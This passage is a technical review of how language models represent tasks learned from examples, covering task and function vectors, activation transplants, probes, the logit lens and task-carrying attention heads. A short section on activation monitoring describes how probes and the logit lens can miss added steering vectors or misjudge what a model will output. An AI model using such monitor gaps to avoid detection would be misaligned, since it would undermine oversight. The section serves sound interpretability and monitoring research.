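The comparison of methods by Xiong and colleagues gives this suggestion some support. They tested the removal of duplicates from a list with ten random selections of examples. On Qwen3-8B, overwriting with a task vector restored 6.9% accuracy on average, whereas adding a function vector restored 55.8%. On Qwen3-4B, the figures were 1.0% and 16.6%. But addition did worse on translation with Qwen3-4B, where the task vector restored 44% and the function vector restored nothing. The two kinds of vector also differ in content, so the experiment does not isolate overwriting as the cause.

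Neither explanation fits the task of choosing the first of five words very well. The task needs no running count, and overwriting did no comparable damage in the LLaMA models that Hendel and colleagues tested, where the vector for choosing the first letter of a list restored accuracy to at least 98%. The Qwen3 list does not include choosing the middle or last of five words, although both seem to require the same kind of information.

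The failure on French may depend on details of the experiment. Xiong and colleagues found that a single task vector restored 63% of few-shot accuracy on a translation task in Qwen3-4B and 72% in Qwen3-8B. Zero-shot accuracy was zero in both models, so one vector was enough to make them translate some inputs correctly.

### Transplants from other format tokens

In the central experiment, Li and colleagues repeat the transplant with each of the other format tokens ("Q", the first colon, the line break and "A"), replacing the token's activation in the zero-shot prompt with the saved one. On most tasks these transplants restored almost nothing, even though probes could identify the task from the same tokens. Only transplanting the pre-answer colon's activation worked on a wide range of tasks.

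The contrast is sharpest between "A" and the colon directly after it. Both tokens come after all the examples and the query, so the attention heads at each can draw on nearly the same information. But the token after "A" is a colon whatever the task, so the model doesn't have to select between producing an antonym and a capital city until it reaches the colon. This fits the "just-in-time" account of Li and colleagues, in which the transferable representation fades after one answer and forms again when the next is due.

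#### Nonzero scores at other tokens

Accuracy above zero at another token, such as "Q" in the Qwen3 models, does not always mean that the transplant has conveyed the task. A disturbed model may simply repeat the beginning of the query. That would be correct every time for choosing the first of five words, and about a third of the time for picking out the one colour or the one fruit in a list of three. Averaged over the fourteen tasks, such repetition would score

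(1 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 14, or about 12%.

LLaMA 30B gave the first item of a list with 96% accuracy without examples, which suggests that models do this readily. When Li and colleagues later moved activations between different positions, they left out prompts whose correct answer was the first word of the query.

#### Reasons for a failed transplant

A transplant from "Q" to "Q" can fail for two reasons. The activation may lack the information that makes the model perform the task, or the later layers may not retrieve that information from "Q". The second problem hardly arises at the final colon, because the model converts the vector there into its answer. Information at "Q" has to be carried forward by an attention head in a later layer, and the heads may make little use of that position in a normal few-shot run, since they can read the examples directly. Moving the activation to a different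 position helps distinguish the two causes, and some activations that fail in their own position do have an effect elsewhere.

Exact-match scoring may also hide partial effects at these tokens. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a finer measure, the average divergence between the probabilities in a few-shot run and those in a run with the vector:

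d = average over queries of KL(P_few-shot ‖ P_vector)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Kwon and colleagues tested four ways of building task representations on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using four text classification datasets and 20 random selections of 30 examples. Lower divergence correlated with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide when a vector works at least moderately well, but it cannot rank transplants that all score near zero, such as those of "Q", the first colon, the line break and "A".

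### One layer and one token at a time

Li and colleagues found that when a researcher overwrites one token's activation at one layer, the colon before the answer is usually the only format token that works. Several features of the experiment could make the task representation look more concentrated than it is.

#### Overwriting

Overwriting cannot fully explain the failures at the other tokens, because the pattern was similar when Li and colleagues added function vectors in Qwen3 instead. Only the vectors taken from the colons tended to work. The researchers selected the attention heads separately for each task and token position, using 16 heads in the 4B model, 32 in the 8B and 64 in the 14B, and searched for the best layer each time.

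This check covers only one of the two model families. In Gemma 3, the function vectors did not induce the tasks at all. Li and colleagues suspect that this is because of how these models normalise their activations and how the residual stream grows over the layers. An added vector of ordinary size may then be too weak to have much effect in later layers.

#### The choice of layers

Li and colleagues searched every third layer of the 4B and 12B Gemma models and every sixth layer of the 27B model. This covered 11 of 34 layers in the 4B model, 16 of 48 in the 12B and 10 of 62 in the 27B. The total layer counts are from the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*.

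The ten layers searched in the 27B model are its ten global-attention layers, counting from zero. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model alternates five layers of local attention, in which a token can draw only on a limited stretch of preceding text, with one layer of global attention. The difference between local and global layers should matter little for prompts short enough to fit into the local window.

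A search in steps of six layers could miss an effect that exists only in a narrow band. Six layers are about 10% of the model's depth, equivalent to roughly three layers in the 28-layer Llama model that Cheng and Zhang used. When they replaced many activations together, the effect was strong at layer 8, had dropped sharply by layer 12 and was almost gone by layer 16. Li and colleagues' spacing would probably have been fine enough to find an effect this wide, though perhaps not its peak. A missed layer is also unlikely to explain the failures at four different tokens in models with different depths.

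Transplanting at only one layer at a time is a more serious limit. In a few-shot run, attention heads can keep bringing information from the examples to the colon in every later layer. After a transplant at layer 29, the later layers receive only the information about the examples that the vector already contained. Xiong and colleagues remove this restriction by recording how the examples change each attention head's output, as a rescaling plus an added vector, and applying these changes at all layers of a zero-shot run. They can also limit the changes to certain kinds of token. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B.

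| Intervention | Translation | Capitalisation | Reversing a list | Removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One task vector | 43.8% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All layers, format tokens only | 67.2% | 100% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| All layers, format, query and answer tokens | 67.2% | 100% | 39.1% | 17.2% |
| Few-shot | 69.5% | 100% | 43.8% | 24.2% |

For translation and capitalisation, changes at the format tokens are enough, and the single vector falls short because it enters at one token and one layer, or because it overwrites the activation already there. For reversing a list, however, even changing every layer at the format tokens restores less than a fifth of few-shot accuracy, and most of the rest depends on also changing activations at the query and answer tokens. The comparison with the single task vector is only approximate, because the method of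 intervention differs as well as its extent. The third and fourth rows use the same method, so they can be compared directly.

#### The choice of tokens

Overwriting one token at a time would miss a representation that needs two or more tokens together, as in the AND gate of Heimersheim and Nanda. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested overwriting several pre-answer tokens at once in Llama-13B, using prompts with arrows. In a zero-shot prompt, one task vector raised average accuracy from 10% to 72%. In prompts with four examples, overwriting the last arrow with a task vector raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%, and overwriting all five arrows raised it to 85.6%, so the additional arrows made little difference. Every vector came from the final arrow of a separate few-shot prompt, so the experiment did not test combinations of "Q", the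 line break and "A".

Li and colleagues also compared only format tokens, which are the natural choice for a transplant because they occur in every prompt and so give a saved activation an obvious place to go. Their comparison leaves out the words of the examples and the query. Cheng and Zhang found that example answers can carry the task when an experimenter replaces all of them together.

The activations at the query's own words also change when examples come before them. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) measures this change in a task where the model has to keep track of a random walk through a graph in the prompt. The paper subtracts the average zero-shot activation at the nodes named in the query from the average few-shot activation at the same nodes. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the resulting vector is nearly at right angles to the task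 vector from the token before the answer.

The angle alone is weak evidence of a second kind of task representation, because almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. The task vector is also a complete activation, much of which is unrelated to the examples, whereas the other vector is a difference, so the common part has been subtracted out. The measurement does establish that examples alter the model's processing of the query before it reaches the pre-answer token, and a transplant at that token cannot reproduce this change.

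## Whether readable and transferable information coincide

To find out why transplants from most format tokens fail, Li and colleagues moved activations between positions. They also checked whether a classifier trained to identify tasks at the other format tokens still works at the pre-answer colon.

### Activations in a different position

Li and colleagues saved the activations at "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A" in prompts with eight examples. They then used each one to replace the activation at the final colon of a zero-shot prompt, and repeated the search for the best layer for each pair of source and target tokens. No attention head has to carry the information forward from that final colon.

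The colon after "Q" partly restored performance on some tasks, though the effect varied with the task and the model. That colon comes before the query, so the model has already condensed some transferable information from the examples by that point.

The other tokens may have done worse for a reason unrelated to the task. Both colons enter the model with the same vector, and words follow both, but a colon always follows "A". An activation from "A" may therefore make the model write a colon, and the answer would then fail the exact-match test even if the activation also contains the task. Counting the wrong answers that begin with a colon would show how much this matters.

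In a reverse experiment, Li and colleagues placed task vectors from the final colon at other tokens of zero-shot prompts. This helped restore the task at several positions in the Qwen3 models, so attention heads in later layers must have carried the information from those positions to the final colon. The ordinary transplants there therefore probably failed because of what the activations contained, not because the model cannot use those positions. Li and colleagues report this result only for Qwen3, so both explanations remain possible for Gemma 3.

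### A classifier at a new position

Li and colleagues used linear classifiers to identify the task from Gemma 3 27B's activations at layer 29, where task vectors most often worked best. They trained the classifiers on activations from format tokens other than the final colon and tested them on activations from the final colon of different prompts. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, or 6% among the list operations, such as reversing a list.

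| Tokens used for training | Accuracy on list operations | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Q", first colon, line break, "A" | 74.5% | 100% |
| "Q", line break, "A" | 80.7% | 100% |

A linear classifier trained at one position can work at another only if the activations for different tasks differ in roughly the same directions at both. So the information that a probe reads at "Q" or the line break is also present, in much the same form, at the colon where transplants succeed. Accuracy was no lower without the colon after "Q", where transplants partly succeed, so that colon does not explain the result.

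Traces of vocabulary could produce the same pattern if attention heads copy them to every format token. Li and colleagues found qualitatively similar results using only tasks with a shared vocabulary. This counts against the vocabulary explanation, but the lists in those tasks still differ in length.

### How far the subspaces overlap

Li and colleagues then compared the classifier's directions with the main directions in which the activations at the final colon vary. Principal component analysis finds these directions. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to the others. If w is a classifier direction and u₁ to u₂₀ are the first 20 components, each of length 1, one way to measure the overlap is

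overlap = [(w·u₁)² + … + (w·u₂₀)²] ÷ ‖w‖²

For the tasks the classifier identified best, including the single-answer tasks, 40 to 60% of the classifier's direction lay within the first 20 components. For most list operations, only 10 to 25% did. Even this lower range is above chance, since a random direction in a 5,000-dimensional space would overlap by 0.4% measured by squared length, as here, or about 6% measured by length.

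When Li and colleagues kept only the 20 components, the classifier still identified over 99% of the simpler tasks, but its accuracy on list operations fell from 74.5% to 34.8%. They conclude that readable and transferable task information occupy partly overlapping subspaces, or sets of directions, and that the overlap depends on the kind of task.

The true overlap may be larger. The paper uses 30 tasks, whose average activations can differ along as many as 29 directions. Twenty components have to leave some of these out, probably the small differences between similar list operations.

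A classifier also tends to avoid directions with a lot of variation, even when they separate the tasks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the standard formula for the best linear classifier between two classes, under simplifying assumptions:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the classes' average activations, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. Suppose two tasks differ equally along two directions, but the variance within each task is nine times larger along the first. Then w is proportional to (1/9, 1), so only about 1% of its squared length lies along the noisier direction, even though that direction accounts for half of the squared difference between the tasks. Principal component analysis would rank the noisier direction first. Overlap can therefore be low even when the main components contain much of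 the difference between tasks.

The same effect can make the best direction for reading a property differ from the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between w and Δμ for truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models, and compared their steering effects at equal levels of disruption to unrelated text. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

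The principal components show the directions along which activations vary, but they don't show which directions make the model perform the task. A more direct test would be to transplant only the part of a task vector that lies in the span of the 20 components, then only the rest, and compare how much accuracy each part restores.

### Reading the answer with the logit lens

Nadaf reports a mismatch in the other direction, with added vectors that work although the logit lens cannot read the correct answer. The lens computes

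scores = U · norm(h)

The vector h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, norm is the model's final rescaling, and U is the matrix that gives every token a score. At the last layer, the result is the model's ordinary output. At an earlier layer, it shows which tokens would score highest if the remaining layers were skipped. The lens needs no training, so it cannot memorise words as a probe can, but it detects only information that is already in the form the model uses for its output.

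Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight wordings, such as "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =". For each wording, Nadaf averaged the final-token activations over 15 few-shot prompts and subtracted the corresponding average for 15 zero-shot prompts. Nadaf then added the difference to zero-shot prompts' activations and reported accuracy at the best layer and strength.

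The vectors depended little on the wording they came from. The eight wordings gave 56 ordered pairs, or 4,032 across all tasks and models. For tasks where steering worked at all, accuracy was on average only 2 to 6 points lower when the vector came from a different wording.

To compare against the lens, Nadaf set a 10% threshold for both methods. The lens counted as correct on a prompt if the answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model.

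| | Added vector works | Added vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps was for capitals on the base Llama model. The added vector gave 88% accuracy with the best wording and 66.5% on average, whereas the lens reached 5.6% at its best layer.

#### Why the lens may have missed the answers

The ratio of 10 to 3 depends on the scoring. Nadaf defines success by the average accuracy across wordings, but the counts match those obtained by using the accuracy of the best wording. For example, naming a thing's category counts as a success on the base Llama model because one wording reached 40%, although the average was 8.5%. If steering is scored by average accuracy and the lens scores are left unchanged, the counts become 9 and 8. This comparison is somewhat biased against steering because the lens scores also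 appear to come from the best wording.

The lens also read runs without the added vector. In seven of the ten cases, the model answered fewer than 10% of those prompts correctly, so there may often have been no correct answer for the lens to find. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B, the lens's top token was right for 47 to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, depending on question type, but for at most 17% of those it answered wrongly.

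The other three cases involve giving the first letter of a word. Nadaf accepted an answer if the expected text appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, so a model that repeated the word would probably have scored perfectly.

Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vectors, which is a fairer comparison. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, this raised the lens's accuracy for the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%. But for capitals on the base Llama model, accuracy did not exceed 7.8% at any later layer. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma redirect the computation without writing the answer in a form the lens can read.

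The Llama result is puzzling because applying the lens at the last layer gives the model's own output. If Nadaf's measurement included that layer, the capital must rarely have been among the most likely first tokens, even though the model gave the right capital up to 88% of the time. The steering test allowed five tokens for the answer and the lens test allowed only one, so answers such as "the city of Paris" could explain the discrepancy.

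Every wording in the study names or describes the task, so a vector could have succeeded without supplying the task itself. For example, a vector that only made the model answer in a single word might have raised accuracy considerably.

#### Other ways to read the answer

An intermediate layer may contain the answer in a form that the logit lens cannot decode. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens instead applies a learned transformation to each layer's activations before the output step. According to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation, this training is necessary because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer.

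Nadaf used a restricted tuned lens that can scale and shift each coordinate but cannot rotate the vector. It recovered the answer in only one of 14 unreadable cases (this comparison lists 14 such cases instead of 10). A less restricted lens might have recovered more answers. Billa's tuned lens raised accuracy on geography questions from 26% to 70% at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

Nadaf then trained a nonlinear probe to predict the answer, using 80% of the inputs for training and the rest for testing, and trained a control probe on the same answers shuffled among the inputs. The real probe had to reach 10% accuracy and beat the control by five points, which it did in five of the ten cases. The clearest case was the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the lens had scored 8.1%, the probe scored 91.2% and the control scored 34.6%.

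The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Three involve the colours of objects, a task with so few possible answers that ten guesses cover most of them. The control scored 88 to 99% on this task across the six models, which left the real probe almost no room to do better. Another case involves synonyms, where most answers occur only once or twice, so the probe may have failed simply because it had not seen the test answers in training. On antonyms, which pose the same difficulty, the probe scored 7.9% on the base Llama model, while the untrained lens scored 62.1%.

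### The task and its answer

Li and colleagues found readable task information at tokens that do not transfer the task, while Nadaf found vectors that work where the answer is unreadable. These results are compatible because the researchers looked for different information in different runs.

| | Li and colleagues | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt whose activations they read | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
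| Information sought | The task | The answer |
| Main reading method | Trained linear probe | Logit lens |
| Intervention | Overwriting with a saved activation | Adding an average difference |

Adding a vector can make the model produce antonyms even when the activations at that layer do not yet indicate a specific answer such as "small", because the answer depends on both the task and the query, which later layers still have to combine. This fits the layers at which Nadaf's two methods worked. For capitals on the base Llama model, the best layer for adding a vector averaged between 6 and 7. When answers were readable with the lens at all, they usually became readable only after layer 20.

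Billa studied vectors that steer towards an answer instead of a task. For "Spanish", for example, Billa took the average activation for prompts with that answer and subtracted the average for prompts with other answers. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the lens's accuracy predicted how strongly such vectors changed the output, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from sets where the lens's accuracy and the vectors' effect were both near zero. Still, it makes sense for the lens to predict how well answer vectors work, since they have to raise the score of a particular token. A task vector has to produce different tokens for different queries, so there is less reason to expect the lens to predict its success.

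Probing and transplanting the same property allows a cleaner comparison. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) does this with a vision transformer that counts the objects in an image. In the middle layers, transplanting the activation at an object could change the model's count, even though linear probes decoded the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes at the objects were more than 90% accurate, but transplants no longer had an effect. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by then attention has stopped carrying information from the objects to the token that produces the answer.

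### Monitoring a model through its activations

A monitor that reads activations may correctly identify a task even when the model is not about to perform it. Because the task signal persists through a few-shot prompt, detecting it at one format token is only weak evidence of what the model will output next. Activations at the token just before the answer are more relevant, but even there a probe may rely on information that does not affect the answer.

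Conversely, a monitor that checks only for the answer can miss an intervention. Nadaf warns that the logit lens may fail to detect added vectors, especially in Llama and Gemma. A probe trained to recognise either the task or the added vector might detect the intervention easily, but Nadaf did not test one.

A probe can also be accurate without tracking the model's behaviour. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked component directions by their importance to a truth probe and by their effect on the model's answers, the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing directions that mattered only to the probe mainly disturbed the probe's reading. A developer can check for this problem by altering the directions a monitor relies on and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes too.

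Being able to detect an error reliably also does not necessarily make it possible to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could flag hallucinations, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. It recommends other responses, such as declining to answer or looking up the information. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in Gemma, where a signal for whether a past gain or loss had been realised was readable but did not reliably control the model's risk choices.

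For some properties, the same direction can be used for both detection and control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that controlled output format also detected it almost perfectly. For hallucination, a dedicated detector scored 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the direction that changed the model's behaviour scored only about 0.7.

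## Attention heads that carry the task

A task vector is a copy of the whole residual stream at one position, so it contains a lot of information unrelated to the task. Information about the examples can reach that position only through attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024. Todd and colleagues looked for the few heads that carry information about the task and built function vectors from their outputs. Later studies chose the heads in other ways, and their findings seem to conflict on whether a model has one representation of a task or a separate one for each style of prompt.

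### Building a function vector

To find the heads, Todd and colleagues needed prompts that look normal but do not show a task, so they shuffled the answers in the examples. If the examples pair "true" with "false" and "big" with "small", a shuffled version might pair "true" with "small" and "big" with "false". Shuffling removes the rule but keeps the layout and vocabulary the same.

1. Run the model on intact few-shot prompts for a task t, keeping only those it answers correctly. For each attention head a, average the head's output at the last token. Call this average āₜ.
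2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃ and record the probability of the correct answer y.
3. Run the same prompt again, but replace the output of one head with āₜ. The change in probability is that head's causal indirect effect, or CIE.
4. Do this for every head, and average each head's effect over many shuffled prompts and all tasks. The result is its average indirect effect, or AIE.
5. Sum the average outputs of the highest-ranked heads. Add the sum to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

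CIE(a) = P(y | p̃, with a set to āₜ) − P(y | p̃)

AIE(a) = average of CIE(a) over shuffled prompts and tasks

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the selected heads

If the model gives "cold" a probability of 5% after a shuffled prompt, and restoring one head's normal output raises it to 12%, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.07. The ranking averages each head's effect across tasks, so the same heads are used for antonyms and capitals, and only their average outputs differ.

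In GPT-J, the ten highest-ranked heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

### What the vectors could do

Todd and colleagues tested the method on models released between 2021 and 2023. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Heads summed | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
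|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy on these queries is therefore 100%, so the restored accuracy is also the fraction of few-shot accuracy recovered. On another 34 tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2.

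The vectors worked better with shuffled examples than with none, probably because shuffled examples still show the layout and the kind of answer. The selection method also favours prompts with shuffled examples, since it ranks heads by their effect on those prompts.

Selecting specific heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the entire residual stream to zero-shot prompts in GPT-J, accuracy across the six tasks was only 9.5%.

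The vectors still worked when the prompt's layout changed, but less well. Across 20 other templates with different prefixes and separators, adding them raised GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J produced the antonym in 2.4% of cases without the vector and 52.7% with it, even though a synonym would fit the sentence. This test was slightly easier to pass, because the vector was applied at every generated token and the antonym could appear anywhere in the first five.

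#### Vocabulary and arithmetic

Raising the probability of certain words may explain much of what the function vector for capital cities does, but it cannot explain the antonym vector. Converted into word scores, the capitals vector favors "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", while the antonym vector favors words about reversal, such as "negate". To test whether these preferences were enough to produce the vectors' effects, Todd and colleagues constructed artificial vectors that matched only the 100 highest-scoring words of the originals. The artificial capitals vector reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original, but the artificial antonym vector reached only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%.

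Some function vectors can also be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task:

last item's capital = last item + first item's capital − first item

When Todd and colleagues added this combined vector to GPT-J, the model named the capital of the last country in a list with 60% accuracy. Accuracy was 15% with a vector extracted directly from examples of the task, and 32% with the examples themselves. The same arithmetic mostly failed when the task was to give the antonym of the last item, where accuracy was 7% with the combined vector and 25% with the examples. Combining vectors may work best when the model selects a word and transforms it in separate steps.

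### Function vectors at other tokens

Todd and colleagues took their function vectors only from the last token. Li and colleagues took theirs from several format tokens in Qwen3, selecting heads separately for each token, and found that the vectors worked mainly when they came from the colon before the answer. The failures at other tokens therefore cannot be explained by heads having been chosen for the wrong position.

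In Gemma 3, their function vectors failed even at that colon, with 16, 48 and 80 heads in the three model sizes. Li and colleagues suspect that the vectors were too weak for these models' growing residual streams. A vector of length 10 noticeably changes a stream of length 100 but hardly affects one of length 1,000. If they are right, Gemma 3 may well have heads that deliver the task.

### Examples and instructions

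Users often describe a task instead of giving examples of it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the heads that matter for instructions with those that matter for examples. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" has no answers to shuffle, so they used other prompts that contain no information about the task: random token strings to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks.

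The resulting instruction function vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But Davidson and colleagues found that the 20 highest-ranked heads for examples and the 20 for instructions had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model.

An overlap of four heads in 20 is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share about 0.4 heads on average (20 × 20 ÷ 1,024). Noise in the ranking is unlikely to explain the differences, because the top heads for instructions changed little when Davidson and colleagues varied the length of the instructions or the type of uninformative prompt.

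Individual heads had smaller effects with instructions than with examples, which suggests that the task depends on more heads when the prompt gives instructions. Davidson and colleagues also selected heads using one kind of prompt and recorded their outputs on the other. In most tests, accuracy fell less when they selected heads with instructions and recorded outputs on examples than when they did the reverse. Heads that matter for instructions thus seem to have a small role with examples, while those that matter most for examples seem to contribute less to following instructions.

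Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if they held different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from intervening more strongly.

Training a model to follow instructions makes its instruction vectors more effective. Across four versions of OLMo 2 7B from successive stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation improved the vectors, while the final stage of reinforcement learning added little. In three base models, inserting the instruction vector from the tuned version raised accuracy almost to the tuned model's level. The later layers of those base models could evidently already use the vector, but the models lacked a good way of forming it from an instruction.

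Davidson and colleagues note that they cannot prove that no common representation exists, only that their method did not find one.

### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, did find heads that the model uses for both kinds of prompt. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of one head in layer 16 corresponds to "cities" when the task is to name capitals, and to "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. For antonyms, the outputs of other heads correspond to "opposite" and "reverse".

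A head counts as a lexical task head for a given prompt style if, in at least 10% of prompts of that style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words for the task. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of these heads qualified both when the prompts gave examples and when they gave instructions.

The threshold is lenient, since a head can qualify while showing no task word in nine prompts out of ten. Chance matches should still be rare, because the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens. Copying is a more serious concern, because the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" already contains "capital" and "city", and a head that merely copies them to the last token would qualify. A head could not qualify this way on the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains neither word. If a head qualifies with both instructions and examples, copying can explain at most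 its result with instructions.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads do the same job when a prompt gives examples as when it gives instructions. They recorded the heads' average outputs for each prompt style, multiplied them by a chosen factor, and patched them into zero-shot prompts. Outputs from the two styles had similar effects. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect when the task was naming its capital. The patches recovered from 10% to 90% of performance depending on the task, so these heads can make up anywhere from a small part to most of the mechanism.

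#### The strength of the signal

The wording of a prompt can change a model's accuracy by a factor of four, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on the same antonym queries. Yang and colleagues found that prompts leading to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts leading to wrong ones. When they gave the model more examples, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy on 14 of the 17 tasks.

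These are correlations, but amplifying the heads' outputs on prompts the model had answered incorrectly corrected some of the answers. It also led other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, to give the correct answer more weight. Amplifying the heads for "Python" by a moderate factor made the model write Python instead of JavaScript in 90% of cases, but too large a factor made it repeat the word "Python".

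Some examples fit more than one task. "Hwasong-6: North Korea" could illustrate either a product's maker or its country of origin. When prompts included such ambiguous examples, the heads for the intended task were less active and the heads for the competing task were more active.

### One task in several formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the heads fixed and compared their outputs, whereas Davidson and colleagues compared sets of heads. They presented seven tasks, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. All the prompts contain examples, so the comparison is only between formats.

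They ranked heads by average indirect effect over all formats, then summed the outputs of the top heads to get a vector for each prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format type were very similar even when the tasks differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

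A task's vectors from different formats could still share a component. Suppose each vector is the sum of a task component of length 1 and a format component of length 3, with all components at right angles to one another. Two tasks in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, while one task in two formats has a similarity of only 1/10, even though its task component is the same in both. The measured 0.90 is consistent with this example. Subtracting each format's average vector before the comparison would show whether the vectors share a task component.

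Patching between prompt formats suggests that some task information carries over. When Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 on average, and three of the top five heads were among the usual function-vector heads. The largest effect in the opposite direction was only 0.02.

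#### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs depend on the task and not on the format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of their 1,050 prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table that has a 1 where two prompts share a task and a 0 elsewhere:

score(a) = Spearman's ρ(similarities of a's outputs, same task or not)

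Summing the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but in all four models tested, the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. There is some overlap further down the rankings. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of top 100 heads share 28, while about ten would be expected by chance.

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix examples of two tasks, one of which is always English-to-French translation. Without an added vector, the model tends to translate. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector while Llama 3.1 70B processed such a prompt with the query "salty".

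| Format that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". Unlike the concept vector, the function vector transferred the language or layout of its source along with the task. In Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples favoured the Spanish antonym, so they do not seem to specify English either.

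Across tasks, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. But concept vectors had very little effect in zero-shot prompts, where nothing indicates the task. Because they can strengthen a task that the prompt already contains but cannot introduce one, they are not transferable task representations in the sense used here.

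### Why the selected heads differ

The three studies appear to disagree about whether a model has a common representation of a task, but they use different criteria to decide which heads are relevant.

| Kind of head | Reason for selecting it | Result across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector head | Restoring its output makes the correct answer more likely | Mostly different heads for examples and instructions; outputs differ between formats |
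| Lexical task head | Its output corresponds to words for the task | Mostly the same heads for examples and instructions |
| Concept-vector head | Its outputs are similar whenever the task is the same | Outputs similar across formats, by design |

A head can meet one criterion and fail the others. For example, its output may correspond to "cities" but have no measurable effect alone because other heads supply the same information, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate. The function-vector ranking would miss such a head because it restores one head at a time. Yang and colleagues patch and amplify a whole set of heads at once, so small contributions can add up. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lexical task heads are largely different from the 20 highest-ranked function-vector heads.

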